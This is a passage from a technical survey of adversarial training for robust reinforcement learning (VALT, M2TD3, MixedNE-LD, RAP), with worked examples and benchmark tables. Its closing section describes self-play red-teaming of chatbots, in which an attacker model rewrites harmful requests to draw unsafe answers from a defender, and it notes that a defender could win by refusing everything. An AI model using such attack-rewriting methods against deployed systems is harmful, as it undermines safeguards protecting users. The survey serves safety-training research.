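$D$ measures the difference between the two distributions, and the temperature $\tau$ sets the size of the penalty for that difference. In the experiments, $p$ is uniform over the permitted observations. The critic's training target is $r + \gamma V^*(s')$.

Alternating training would give the adversary a value function of its own, $G(s, \tilde s)$, for its future reward after presenting $\tilde s$. VALT's symmetry theorem makes this second function unnecessary. It holds the protagonist's policy fixed and has two main conditions:

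- The protagonist's worst-case update is a contraction, which means that each update reduces the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size.
- The adversary's value function has the form $G(s, \tilde s) = -\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\tilde s)}[Q'(s, a)]$ for some bounded function $Q'$.

The adversary's update is then also a contraction, and the adversary's optimal value in each state is $-V^*(s)$. The framework also assumes that the prior gives positive probability to every observation the adversary may choose, and that $D$ belongs to a family of smooth, convex measures that includes the KL divergence.

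To prove the theorem, Nakanishi and colleagues substitute the expression for $G$ into the adversary's update. The adversary's immediate reward is the average of $-r(s, a)$ over the protagonist's actions. Its future reward is the maximum of the negative of the protagonist's corresponding quantity, which equals minus that quantity's minimum. One adversary update therefore equals one protagonist update, averaged over the protagonist's actions and negated, so the two value functions remain opposites after every update. Since both updates are contractions, each function converges to a single limit, and these limits are also opposites.

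The optimal adversary's value always satisfies the condition on the form of $G$, though the paper acknowledges that the condition may look restrictive. A single exact update puts any bounded $G$ into this form, because the false observation affects the reward and the next state only through the action. This would not be true of a push on Hopper's foot, which changes the next state directly.

A second theorem states that, with the adversary fixed, an exact update of the protagonist's policy never lowers its action values. The proof assumes that the new policy can reach its ideal action probabilities in every true state. This may be impossible when two states produce the same observation, because a policy without memory must respond to both in the same way. Neither theorem covers training in which both players keep changing.

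### Choosing the false observation

When $D$ is the KL divergence, the best choice for the adversary is the soft worst-case distribution

$$\nu^*(\tilde s \mid s) = \frac{p(\tilde s \mid s)\, \exp(-V(s, \tilde s)/\tau)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With a uniform prior, this is the same kind of rule that QARL's adversary follows in a quantal response equilibrium. Suppose there are three candidate observations and the temperature is 2:

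| Observation | Value | $\exp(-V/2)$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.0067 | 4% |
| B | 8 | 0.0183 | 11% |
| C | 4 | 0.1353 | 84% |

The adversary mostly presents C, which does the most damage. At a temperature of 20, the probabilities would be 29, 32 and 39 per cent.

The average value under the adversary is 4.71, and the penalty for departing from the prior adds 1.15, which gives $V^* = 5.86$. The contraction proof applies to this total, but the training loss in the paper's appendix omits the penalty, so its target uses 4.71. This average can amplify errors in the critic. If the estimates for A and B are 0.1 too low and the estimate for C is 0.1 too high, the adversary's probabilities also change, and the average rises by 0.13. The contraction guarantee therefore does not extend to a version without the penalty in which the adversary adjusts immediately to changes in the critic.

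*Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the method. It approximates the distribution by drawing several candidate observations from the prior, weighting them as in the table and picking one. However, a small set of candidates may not include any of the most harmful observations. The prior can also be Gaussian, which suits ordinary sensor noise.

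VALT-SOFT trains a network to approximate the distribution, using states from the replay buffer. Every 1,000 steps on Ant and every 2,000 on the other tasks, it resets this adversary model to its initial weights and retrains it against the current critic and protagonist. The model stays fixed in between, so the protagonist makes up to 2,000 updates against one adversary, whereas the convergence proof for the linear-quadratic game allows only one update per adversary.

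VALT-EPS chooses observations without an adversary network. With probability $\kappa$ it uses the worst observation that a gradient search finds, and otherwise it draws one uniformly from the permitted range. In the example with $\kappa = 0.5$, a perfect search would give C a probability of 67 per cent and A and B about 17 per cent each. The actual search may miss the worst observation because it starts at a random point and takes only two steps in the direction that lowers the critics' average estimate for the protagonist's mean action.

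During training, $\kappa$ rises steadily from 0 to 1. On HalfCheetah, it reaches 1 after 800,000 of the 1 million steps. From then on, VALT-EPS trains only on observations from the search, and uniform noise no longer weakens the attack.

### Losses and stored data

Both versions extend SAC and, like it, use the lower of two critics' estimates in the target,

$$y = r + \gamma \left[Q^-(s', a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid \tilde s')\right],$$

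where $\tilde s'$ comes from the adversary and $a'$ from the protagonist's response to it.

| Network | What the update does | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Two critics | Bring $Q(s, a)$ closer to $y$ | Target critics, protagonist and adversary |
| Protagonist | Raises $V(s, \tilde s)$ for observations from the adversary | Critics and adversary |
| Adversary model (VALT-SOFT only) | Lowers $V(s, \tilde s) + \tau \log \nu(\tilde s \mid s)$ | Critics and protagonist |

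On most tasks, the protagonist's loss also includes a smoothness penalty. A short gradient search finds the permitted observation that changes the protagonist's action distribution most. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence between the action distribution for that observation and the one for the true state.

Suppose a stored transition has a reward of 1 and leads to the state in the example, where A is the true observation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, ordinary SAC would use a target of $1 + 0.99 \times 10 = 10.9$. VALT-SOFT's average target is $1 + 0.99 \times 4.71 = 5.66$. The protagonist's update mostly uses C as input, but the critic still evaluates the resulting action in the true state. The protagonist thus learns to choose actions that remain useful when the observation it receives is false.

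The buffer stores $(s, a, r, s')$ but not the false observation. The one-step target needs no importance ratio for either player, for the same reason as in action-robust DDPG. With one batch of 256 transitions per step, the program draws each stored transition 256 times on average, though prioritised replay favours those with large errors.

### Which states enter the buffer

As in other methods with a replay buffer, the stored states may differ from those the current players would visit. If the protagonist sees only true observations during data collection, it will mostly visit states in which the robot is under control. Although the critic's target includes a false observation at the next step, the buffer will contain few states that follow a series of successful attacks. VALT-SOFT therefore lets its adversary act during some or all of the data collection.

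The table shows how this share affects the median policy. The worst score is the lowest average return under any attack in the test. The HalfCheetah runs have no smoothness penalty, while the Ant runs include one.

| Task | Disturbed share of data collection | Undisturbed return | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0% | 9083 | 1290 |
| HalfCheetah | 50% | 7782 | 2660 |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 6100 | 3329 |
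| Ant | 0% | 6062 | 40 |
| Ant | 50% | 6719 | 2757 |
| Ant | 100% | 6069 | 2908 |
| Ant | 100%, with a falling temperature | 6420 | 3022 |

On HalfCheetah, more disturbance gives more protection but lowers the undisturbed return. According to the main text, collecting only disturbed data made VALT-SOFT's training collapse on Ant because the protagonist became too pessimistic, and an even mix generally worked well. The problem looks milder in Appendix E.3, where three of eight runs with only disturbed data got stuck in poor behaviour, compared with the usual two. A difference of one run could easily be chance, and the median policy was slightly more robust than with the even mix. On this evidence, using no disturbed data on Ant is much more harmful than using only disturbed data, as it gave a worst score of 40.

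Lowering the temperature from 1,000 to 4 during training avoided the stuck runs. The false observations then become harmful only gradually, like the pushes in QARL.

During data collection, VALT-EPS adds uniform noise to the observations instead of running its gradient search, which would take too long at every simulated step. It adds this noise throughout data collection on Ant and for half of it on the other tasks. The buffer may therefore contain few states that result from the worst observations, even though the critic's target uses those observations.

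### Worst scores on four tasks

Nakanishi and colleagues compared VALT with on-policy and off-policy methods. Robust-PPO and Robust-SAC add the smoothness penalty to PPO and SAC but train without an adversary. The table shows each policy's worst score. The numbers in parentheses are simulated steps, in millions.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-PPO | 2839 (5) | 1528 (5) | 281 (5) | 3196 (10) |
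| ATLA-PPO | 3504 (10) | 1806 (10) | 2359 (10) | 2408 (20) |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 3235 (10) | 1020 (10) | 1625 (10) | 2700 (20) |
| WocaR-PPO | 1566 (2) | 1575 (2) | 3791 (2) | −637 (10) |
| SAC | −51 (1) | 2979 (0.5) | 337 (1.5) | −1953 (3) |
| Robust-SAC | 2026 (1) | 2947 (0.5) | 5180 (1.5) | 68 (3) |
| SAC-PPO | 1823 (6) | 3198 (5.5) | 1343 (6.5) | −354 (13) |
| VALT-EPS | 4647 (1) | 3212 (0.5) | 3442 (1.5) | 1487 (3) |
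| VALT-SOFT | 3584 (1) | 2986 (0.5) | 4981 (1.5) | 2757 (3) |

VALT-EPS showed its clearest gain on HalfCheetah, where it scored 4,647 after 1 million steps, compared with 1,823 for SAC-PPO after 6 million and 3,504 for ATLA-PPO after 10 million. However, this protection came with a lower undisturbed return, 6,027 compared with 10,985 for plain SAC. On Hopper, plain SAC already did almost as well as the best method, so there was little room for adversarial training to improve results against the false observations in this test.

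Robust-SAC, which is simpler than VALT, had the best result on Walker2d (5,180). Robust-PPO also scored higher than VALT-SOFT on Ant (3,196 versus 2,757), but it trained for 10 million steps and VALT-SOFT for 3 million.

Each result comes from a single policy. Nakanishi and colleagues trained each method eight times, picked the run with the median result, and tested it for 20 episodes. The published standard deviations therefore measure variation between episodes, not between training runs. The researchers also chose whether to include the smoothness penalty by comparing worst scores for each method and task, which makes the table somewhat optimistic. On Walker2d, for example, VALT-EPS scored 3,442 without the penalty and 323 with it.

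The attacks were more thorough than in most of the tests of pushes and altered actions. Each policy faced eight kinds of attack, including newly trained ATLA and PA-AD adversaries. Nakanishi and colleagues trained about 70 PPO attackers and a few SAC attackers for each of these two kinds, and reported the lowest score. One attack on the SAC methods used the protagonist's own action-value critic to find harmful observations. PPO has no action-value critic, so its policies faced an attack based on a state-value critic instead. Without the action-value attack, VALT-SOFT's worst score on Ant would have been 3,088, close to Robust-PPO's.

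Computing time did not fall in proportion to the number of simulated steps. On the same type of processor, training on HalfCheetah took 4.2 hours for SAC, 9.7 for VALT-EPS, 10.1 for VALT-SOFT and 13.5 for SAC-PPO. VALT-EPS spends much of its time on gradient searches, and VALT-SOFT has to retrain its adversary model. Needing fewer steps would matter more on a real robot or in a slow simulator.

### Which parts of VALT matter

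On Ant, VALT-SOFT needs both its adversary and the smoothness penalty. The worst score was 68 with the penalty alone (Robust-SAC), 74 with the adversary alone, and 2,757 with both. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that a protagonist cannot cope with the adversary unless its policy is reasonably smooth, and that an abrupt policy also makes the adversary harder to train.

The VALT paper also tested removing the adversary from one update at a time. Removing it from the protagonist's update ruined training, and the finished policy did badly even when tested without disturbances. In runs without the smoothness penalty, VALT-EPS's undisturbed return fell from 6,251 to 3 and VALT-SOFT's from 3,293 to 993. The critic's target still assumed harmful observations, but the protagonist was no longer learning to respond to them, so the estimated values may have become more and more pessimistic. WocaR's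 failure with SAC looked similar.

Removing the adversary from the critic's target did less damage. With the smoothness penalty, the worst score fell from 1,487 to 1,155 for VALT-EPS and from 2,757 to 1,398 for VALT-SOFT. Without the penalty, the change slightly raised the worst scores. The symmetry theorem requires a critic that accounts for future attacks, but these results give only limited evidence that such a critic's long-term worst-case values make VALT robust. Training the protagonist on harmful observations had the larger effect, even when the critic that selected them assumed no later attacks.

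## Many adversaries instead of one: M2TD3, Langevin sampling and populations

VALT-SOFT spreads its attacks over several false observations. Most other schemes train the protagonist against one adversary at a time, and that adversary may exploit only one of the protagonist's weaknesses. The protagonist then learns to resist that attack but may become worse at resisting others.

Three methods from 2020 to 2022 use several adversaries instead of one. M2TD3 compares several sets of simulator parameters at each update. MixedNE-LD adds noise to its gradient steps so that the adversary can move from one attack to another. RAP (robustness via adversary populations) draws one of several adversary networks for each episode.

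### Wind from two sides

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) describes a robot that has to walk east while an adversary controls a side wind. For example, suppose the wind $w$ ranges from −1 (full strength from the south) to 1 (full strength from the north). The robot leans into the wind by an amount $x$ between −0.8 and 0.8, and its payoff is $1 - (x - w)^2$.

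Suppose the robot starts upright in a north wind of 0.2. An adversary that follows its gradient lowers the payoff by strengthening this wind until $w = 1$. The robot learns to lean at 0.8 and earns 0.96. A slightly weaker wind would raise the payoff, so the adversary stays there. A full south wind would cut the payoff to −2.24, but the adversary never reaches it by small gradient steps.

An adversary that searches the whole range does find the south wind. If the robot then trains until it has fully adapted, it leans to −0.8, the adversary switches back to the north wind, and the cycle repeats. The robot earns 0.96 at the end of every phase, but a change of wind would still reduce its payoff to −2.24.

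Training against both winds ends the alternation. The average payoff over the two full-strength winds is $-x^2$, so the robot learns to stand upright. Its payoff is then 0 against either wind, and no other lean guarantees as much. Training at each step against whichever wind is currently worse has a similar effect. With gradient steps of size 0.1, it leaves the robot within about 0.11 of upright.

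Giving a single adversary a random policy does not solve the problem. Standard policies draw new noise at every time step, so a wind that blows randomly from both sides largely cancels out over an episode. The robot needs practice with a wind that blows steadily from the north in some episodes and from the south in others.

### Candidate simulators in M2TD3

M2TD3 (max-min TD3) is for simulators with uncertain physical parameters, such as mass or friction. In *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) assume that these parameters, $\omega$, stay fixed during an episode. The adversary is a list of five candidate values for $\omega$, not a network. The program first draws these values at random from the permitted range.

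The critic, $Q(s, a, \omega)$, takes the parameters as an input, and the buffer stores them with every transition. As in TD3, the target uses the lower of two critics' estimates:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{j=1,2} Q_j^-(s', a', \omega).$$

M2TD3 applies TD3's smoothing noise to $\omega$ as well as to the next action $a'$.

Because the critic receives the parameters $\omega$, M2TD3 needs no importance ratio when the candidates change. The protagonist doesn't receive $\omega$, so it has to learn one policy for the whole range of parameters.

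At every second time step, M2TD3 updates the protagonist and the candidates:

1. Draw 100 stored states and compute the protagonist's current action in each.
2. Average the critic's estimate over these states for each candidate, and pick the candidate with the lowest average.
3. Change the protagonist's weights to raise this average, and the chosen candidate to lower it. The other four candidates get no gradient.
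4. Update each candidate's share, a moving average of how often it has been the lowest.
5. Replace a candidate with a new random draw if its share has fallen to 5 per cent or less, or if it is within 0.1 of another candidate.

For example, if the averages for five friction values are 210, 180, 260, 250 and 195, only the second friction value changes, and the protagonist trains against that value alone.

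Gradient steps refine the worst parameter value found so far, while the replacement rule swaps unused candidates for random draws that can reveal a different weakness. The shares change faster after short episodes, which suggest that the robot has met a bad parameter value and fallen. If the critic never rates a new candidate lowest, its share drops from 20 to 5 per cent after about 1,390 policy updates when episodes last 1,000 steps, but after about 70 when they last 50.

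For the first 100,000 steps, M2TD3 draws the parameters it simulates uniformly from the permitted range. After that it draws them from around the candidates, favouring those with large shares, and it narrows the spread over the first half of training. The critic needs data from the whole range to compare candidates correctly, but the protagonist mainly needs states that occur under the worst parameters. Step 2 still evaluates every candidate on the same stored states, including states that would rarely occur under that candidate's physics.

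Tanabe and colleagues update both players simultaneously because alternating between complete best replies can diverge. Their example is the function $y^2 - x^2 + \alpha xy$, where one player chooses $x$ to raise it and the other chooses $y$ to lower it. With $\alpha = 3$, each best reply is 1.5 times the size of the opponent's value, so each pair of replies multiplies the distance from the solution by 2.25. Each simultaneous gradient step of size 0.1 reduces the squared distance by 27 per cent. RARL's phases need not run to a complete best reply, and Tanabe and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early mitigates the problem.

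### M2TD3 on 19 tasks

Tanabe and colleagues tested the methods on 19 tasks in six MuJoCo environments, with one to three uncertain parameters per task. They trained ten policies per method on each task, for 2 to 5 million steps. They evaluated each policy on a grid with ten values per parameter, running 30 episodes at each grid point, and took the lowest average return as the worst case. With so few parameters, a grid is unlikely to miss a weakness, so this test may be more reliable than training a new adversary to search for bad parameters.

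The main baseline was domain randomisation, which draws new parameters uniformly for each episode and maximises the average return. The table shows worst-case returns on six of the tasks.

| Task | Uncertain parameters | TD3, normal physics only | Domain randomisation (TD3) | RARL (DDPG) | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2 | Torso and leg mass | 1590 | 1640 | −1770 | 4130 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | Friction, torso and thigh mass | −610 | 1090 | −810 | 930 |
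| Hopper 1 | Friction, 0.1 to 3 | 400 | 528 | 332 | 621 |
| Small Hopper 1 | Friction, 0.1 to 2 | 2840 | 3420 | 510 | 2880 |
| InvertedPendulum 1 | Pole mass | 24 | 318 | 153 | 822 |
| Walker 2 | Friction and torso mass | 280 | 2310 | 60 | 3140 |

M2TD3 had better worst-case performance than domain randomisation on 13 of the 19 tasks, while domain randomisation had a better average return on 13 tasks. On Small Hopper 1, M2TD3 was barely better than TD3 trained on normal physics alone. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that when performance varies little over the permitted range, maximising the average already gives a good worst case, and solving the harder max-min problem only produces worse policies.

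RARL's results are very low, but the version tested used DDPG with a replay buffer and a critic that did not take the parameters as an input, so it had the stale-data problem that the original RARL avoided. M2-DDPG, a version of M2TD3 built on DDPG, beat it on all 19 tasks. M2-DDPG scored much lower than M2TD3 on many of them, with a worst case of 850 on Walker 2 compared with 3,140, so the better base algorithm accounts for much of M2TD3's performance.

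M2-DDPG also beat M3DDPG on 17 tasks. M3DDPG is an earlier method that computes its target using the worst parameters at every next step, as if the floor's friction could change in mid-stride. M3DDPG's low scores fit the concern that such an adversary makes a policy needlessly cautious when the physics is constant, though M2-DDPG's multiple candidates may also have helped.

On HalfCheetah with only friction uncertain, the policy had several weaknesses, and the worst friction value moved between 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0 during training. M2TD3's candidates followed this change, so it trained mostly against values near 0.1 and 4.0 early on and near 0.5 in the middle of training.

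An ablation on InvertedPendulum 1 tested how much the number of candidates matters. The table gives averages and standard errors over ten runs.

| Version | Worst-case return |
|---|---|
| One candidate | 577 ± 129 |
| Five candidates | 822 ± 113 |
| Ten candidates | 907 ± 89 |
| Five, without replacing close candidates | 907 ± 88 |
| Five, without replacing rarely chosen candidates | 541 ± 145 |

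Five candidates did no better than one unless M2TD3 replaced those it rarely chose, so new random draws may matter more than the number of candidates. The evidence is weak, since the gap between one and five candidates is only 1.4 times its standard error and the ablation covers a single task. Removing the distance rule did no harm. If the program measures distance in the simulator's own units, the rule's threshold of 0.1 is one three-hundredth of the range of pole masses, and the rule would rarely have applied.

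The SoftM2TD3 variant trains the protagonist on all five candidates at once, weighting each by its share. Its worst-case results were similar to M2TD3's overall, better on some tasks and worse on others.

### Noisy gradient steps in MixedNE-LD

*Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) starts from a game in which each player chooses a probability distribution over complete policies. In the wind example, the adversary would choose the north or south wind with equal probability at the start of each episode. An equilibrium of this game is called a mixed Nash equilibrium (the "MixedNE" in the algorithm's name).

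Nobody can store a general distribution over the weights of a neural network, so MixedNE-LD draws samples by Langevin dynamics, which means taking gradient steps with added random noise. Let $\theta$ be the protagonist's weights and $\phi$ the adversary's. The updates are

$$\theta^{(k+1)} = \theta^{(k)} + \eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta^{(k)}, \phi_t) + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\sigma\,\xi,$$

$$\phi^{(k+1)} = \phi^{(k)} - \eta\,\nabla_\phi J(\theta_t, \phi^{(k)}) + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\sigma\,\xi',$$

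where $\xi$ and $\xi'$ are fresh draws from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise.

If the protagonist stays fixed and the steps are small, the adversary's weights eventually follow a distribution proportional to $\exp(-J/\sigma^2)$. Suppose the robot leans slightly north, at 0.2. A full north wind gives it a payoff of 0.36 and a full south wind −0.44. With $\sigma = 1$, the adversary is about 2.2 times as likely to be at the full south wind as at the full north wind. With $\sigma = 0.1$, it would eventually be at the south wind almost all the time. But an adversary that starts with a north wind must pass through weaker winds, which give the robot a higher payoff, and with so little noise this could take an extremely long time.

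MixedNE-LD takes $K$ noisy steps for each player while the opponent's weights stay fixed at $\phi_t$ or $\theta_t$. It keeps a running average of the results,

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\bar\theta + \beta\,\theta^{(k+1)},$$

and then moves the protagonist to $\theta_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,\theta_t + \beta\,\bar\theta$. The adversary does the same with its own weights.

The result is a single network per player, which is a crude summary of a distribution with two peaks. For example, a full north wind and a full south wind average to no wind. The experiments used $\beta = 0.9$, which puts most of the weight on the latest sample, so the average usually stays close to one particular adversary.

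### What the theory of MixedNE-LD covers

The theory concerns games with one number per player, such as

$$f(\theta, \phi) = \theta^2\phi^2 - \theta\phi,$$

where the first player raises $f$ and the second lowers it. The equilibrium is $(0, 0)$. Both slopes also vanish wherever $\theta\phi = 0.5$, and there the first player is at the bottom of a valley. It could raise the payoff from −0.25 by moving either way, but its gradient is zero.

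Kamalaruban and colleagues proved that, as the step size approaches zero, ordinary gradient updates and extrapolation both end on this curve whenever $\theta\phi$ starts above 0.5. Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of $f$, keeps $\theta\phi$ constant in the same limit, so it cannot reach the equilibrium from those starting points either. This failure differs from the endless cycling on $xy$ because training appears to have converged.

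Noise dislodges the players from the curve. After two noisy steps from a point on it, the expected value of $\theta\phi$ falls by

$$4\eta^2\left[\eta(\theta^2 + \phi^2) + 14\eta^2\right].$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and both players at 0.707, this is 0.0096, so the product falls from 0.5 to about 0.490 on average. This calculation uses $\sigma = 1$. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the value used in the demonstrations on the same functions, the product falls by only about 0.0000004. The result covers just two steps, without the inner loop or the averaging, and does not prove that MixedNE-LD reaches the equilibrium. It also does not apply directly to neural networks.

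### MixedNE-LD with and without an adversary

In their main experiments, Kamalaruban and colleagues added noisy steps to action-robust DDPG in the mixing game, where the adversary contributed a tenth of the executed action. They left the replay buffer, the shared critic and its target unchanged. The baselines used ordinary gradient steps or extrapolation. They trained each method for 500,000 steps with five seeds on eight MuJoCo tasks.

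The graphs show that MixedNE-LD generally kept more of its return when mass or friction changed. It also did well on InvertedPendulum, where Tessler and colleagues had trouble. However, Kamalaruban and colleagues reported the best of 24 combinations of noise settings for MixedNE-LD on each task and the best of six for each baseline, so MixedNE-LD had more chances to score well by luck.

The inner loop gave it a further advantage, because each inner step also draws a new batch and trains the critic. $K$ starts at 1, reaches 2 after about 69,000 outer updates and 15 after about 271,000. If the program makes one outer update per simulated step, a full run includes about 4.7 million inner steps, compared with 500,000 updates for the baselines, so the critic gets about nine times as much training on the same amount of simulation.

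The extra updates don't seem to explain everything. Kamalaruban and colleagues also tested a simpler version with no adversary and $K$ set to 1, which is ordinary DDPG with noisy policy updates. They report that it did about as well as the full method, and as well as or better than the baselines that trained with an adversary. The benefit may therefore come mainly from noise in the protagonist's own updates. This noise might help by favouring policies that still work after small changes to their weights, and such policies may also cope better with changed physics. The results give little evidence that sampling several adversaries made the policies robust.

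The noise also decays, halving about every 14,000 updates and falling below 1 per cent of its starting level after 100,000. For most of the run, the updates are close to ordinary gradient updates, so the protagonist no longer faces a varied set of adversaries.

### A population of adversary networks

In RAP, Vinitsky and colleagues represent several adversaries more directly by giving each its own network with different random starting weights. An adversary adds its action to the protagonist's motor commands, which lie between −1 and 1, and can change each command by at most 0.25. The program limits the two actions separately because a limit on their sum would let the protagonist cancel the disturbance by always using full power.

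RAP picks one adversary uniformly at random at the start of each episode and keeps it until the episode ends. After collecting 100,000 time steps, it updates all the networks with PPO, training the protagonist on every episode and each adversary only on the episodes it took part in. It then discards the batch, as RARL does.

RAP's protagonist maximises its average return over the population, while M2TD3's protagonist trains against the worst candidate. The average depends on how many adversaries share a strategy. In the wind example, if two adversaries blow from the north and one from the south, the robot leans north by a third. The south wind then reduces the robot's payoff to −0.78, and no small change would help the two northern adversaries. RAP has no rule for replacing similar adversaries and relies on different starting weights and noisy gradients to keep them different.

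Vinitsky and colleagues trained ten protagonists for each population size and tested them with altered friction on different parts of the robot's body and the floor. The table shows average returns over eight such tests.

| Task | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
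| Ant | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

A population of adversaries clearly helped on Hopper and helped moderately on HalfCheetah, but made almost no difference on Ant. In a separate set of Hopper tests with changed mass and friction, the return was 1,182 with no adversary, 1,094 with one and 2,039 with three. Pinto and colleagues, by contrast, had found that one adversary helped on Hopper, and Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that this was because that adversary's forces acted on carefully chosen parts of the body.

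The Hopper average obscures poor results that persisted on three of the eight tests. On the other five, training with three adversaries gave returns of about 2,100 to 2,200, compared with about 1,200 for one. On the three weak tests, it gave about 600, barely above the 560 without any adversary, while domain randomisation scored about 1,700. Adding adversaries may not help against changes in physics that altered motor commands cannot imitate.

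Domain randomisation had a different problem on HalfCheetah, where its protagonist learned to do very well at low friction but gave up performance elsewhere. Training on a range with higher friction largely solved this. RAP does not require a designer to choose such a range, but the limit on the adversaries' actions still matters.

On Hopper, the average test return rose as the population grew to three adversaries, then roughly declined through the largest population of 11. Every population size used the same total amount of simulation, so each adversary had about 33,000 steps per batch in a population of three but only about 9,000 in a population of 11. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the adversaries in large populations were undertrained, but they did not test whether more data would help.

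### Unfamiliar adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues also swapped adversaries between training runs. A protagonist trained with one adversary earned high returns against it but did very poorly against adversaries from other runs. The robot that learned to lean north has the same problem. Protagonists trained with three adversaries kept most of their return after a swap.

The swap test can reveal a weak policy, but a good result is only limited evidence that a policy is robust, because the new adversaries had trained against a different protagonist. The results for three adversaries are also averages over all three from each run, which may hide a low return against one of them.

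Tanabe and colleagues ran a retrained-adversary test with the forces that Pinto and colleagues used. In this test, M2TD3 trained with one adversary network instead of five candidates. Tanabe and colleagues then trained three new adversaries against each of five finished protagonists, for 2 million steps per adversary. They measured the protagonist's return every 100,000 steps and kept the lowest value. The table shows the averages.

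| Task | TD3 | Domain randomisation | RARL (TD3) | M2TD3, one adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,200 | 11,200 | 10,000 | 10,700 |
| Hopper | 500 | 1,790 | 820 | 2,640 |
| InvertedPendulum | 30 | 230 | 40 | 830 |
| Swimmer | 96 | 60 | 80 | 114 |
| Walker2d | 3,740 | 3,610 | 3,110 | 4,260 |

RARL did worse than M2TD3 on every task and worse than plain TD3 on three. M2TD3's critic received both players' actions, while RARL's appears to have received only the protagonist's. This result therefore favours a joint critic, but it doesn't show whether using several adversaries helps. The standard errors are also large. On Hopper, they are 840 for M2TD3 and 1,250 for domain randomisation, so the two methods' results are not clearly different.

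MixedNE-LD's gains did not persist when other researchers trained new adversaries against it. It scored below RARL on average in the QARL tests and in the later RACER tests by Wu and colleagues. Both comparisons used SAC instead of DDPG. SAC already rewards randomness, so the added noise may have less to improve.

### Candidates, inner steps and networks compared

The three methods spend their extra resources in different places.

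| Method | What it multiplies | Simulated steps per run | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | Candidate parameters (5) | 2 to 5 million | 500 critic estimates per policy update instead of 100 |
| MixedNE-LD | Inner gradient steps (up to 15) | 500,000 | About nine times as many network updates |
| RAP | Adversary networks (3 or 5) | 70 million | Memory, and less data for each adversary |

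Each extra candidate in M2TD3 consists of one to three numbers and adds only 100 critic estimates per policy update, with no extra simulation or gradient calculation. The list of candidates can therefore grow easily as long as the adversary only sets a few fixed parameters. An adversary that reacts to the robot's state needs a whole network, and M2TD3 would have to store and train several of those.

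MixedNE-LD needs no extra simulation either, but its inner steps have to run one after another, so more processors would not shorten the loop much. Kamalaruban and colleagues call the full method computationally demanding and, for practical use, recommend the version with one inner step and no adversary.

RAP took 70 million steps more because it uses fresh data than because it uses a population, since the runs with one adversary took just as many. Vinitsky and colleagues found that running time did not increase with more adversaries, because the program can process all their networks together, but their machines ran out of memory at 11. They also suggest an alternative that uses fewer resources, a single adversary network that takes a random number as an extra input. If that number stayed fixed for an episode, the network could learn to produce wind from the north for some values and from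 the south for others.

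## Learning from groups of sampled attacks: language models and driving

In action-robust DDPG, CoDRA and M2TD3, the adversary uses the slope of a critic to decide how to change its action. This works for forces and friction values because they can change by small amounts. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and cannot be changed this way. Schemes that train one language model to attack another therefore sample several texts, score or rank them, and make the better ones more probable. ADV-0, a method for autonomous driving, does the same with the paths of other traffic.

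### Who plays and who keeps score

The protagonist is now a chatbot that should handle harmful requests safely and still answer harmless ones. In each exchange, the adversary rewrites a seed request without changing its intent, the protagonist answers the rewritten version, and a judge model evaluates the result. Some seed requests are harmless, because otherwise the protagonist could win by refusing everything.

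*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, which trains one network to play both attacker and defender, with a different instruction for each role. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced AdvGame, which uses two networks. AdvGRPO, from *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), also uses two networks but trains them in turn.

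| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Shared | Separate | Separate |
| Judge | A 7-billion-parameter classifier, WildGuard | A language model that picks the better of two texts | GPT-4.1, which gives scores from 0 to 1 |
| Schedule | Both roles in every update | Both networks at every step | Ten steps for each network in turn |
| Comparison | All of one role's texts in a batch | Two texts | A group of texts for the same request |

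In all three methods, each player's loss is computed only on the tokens that player wrote, with the opponent's text as input. In Self-RedTeam, these tokens include private reasoning that the opponent never sees. But the attacker's and defender's losses update the same weights, so training the model to attack can change how it defends. Paulus and colleagues object that a network able to write harmful attacks on request is necessarily unsafe as a defender.

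AdvGame also argues against zero-sum rewards, because an adversary that wins whenever the protagonist answers badly can win by making the protagonist write gibberish. It instead rewards the adversary when the protagonist complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Self-RedTeam keeps zero-sum rewards for harm and refusals, and adds rewards for a correct format and for preserving the seed's intent.

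Liu and colleagues proved that at a Nash equilibrium of an idealised version of the zero-sum game, the protagonist answers every prompt in a way the judge rates as safe. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, the adversary could send only that prompt and limit the protagonist's reward to −1, but the protagonist could get at least 0 by refusing every prompt. The theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium.

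### Advantages without a critic

AdvGRPO takes its update from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which resembles PPO but has no critic. It samples several texts for one request and compares each score $r_i$ with the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

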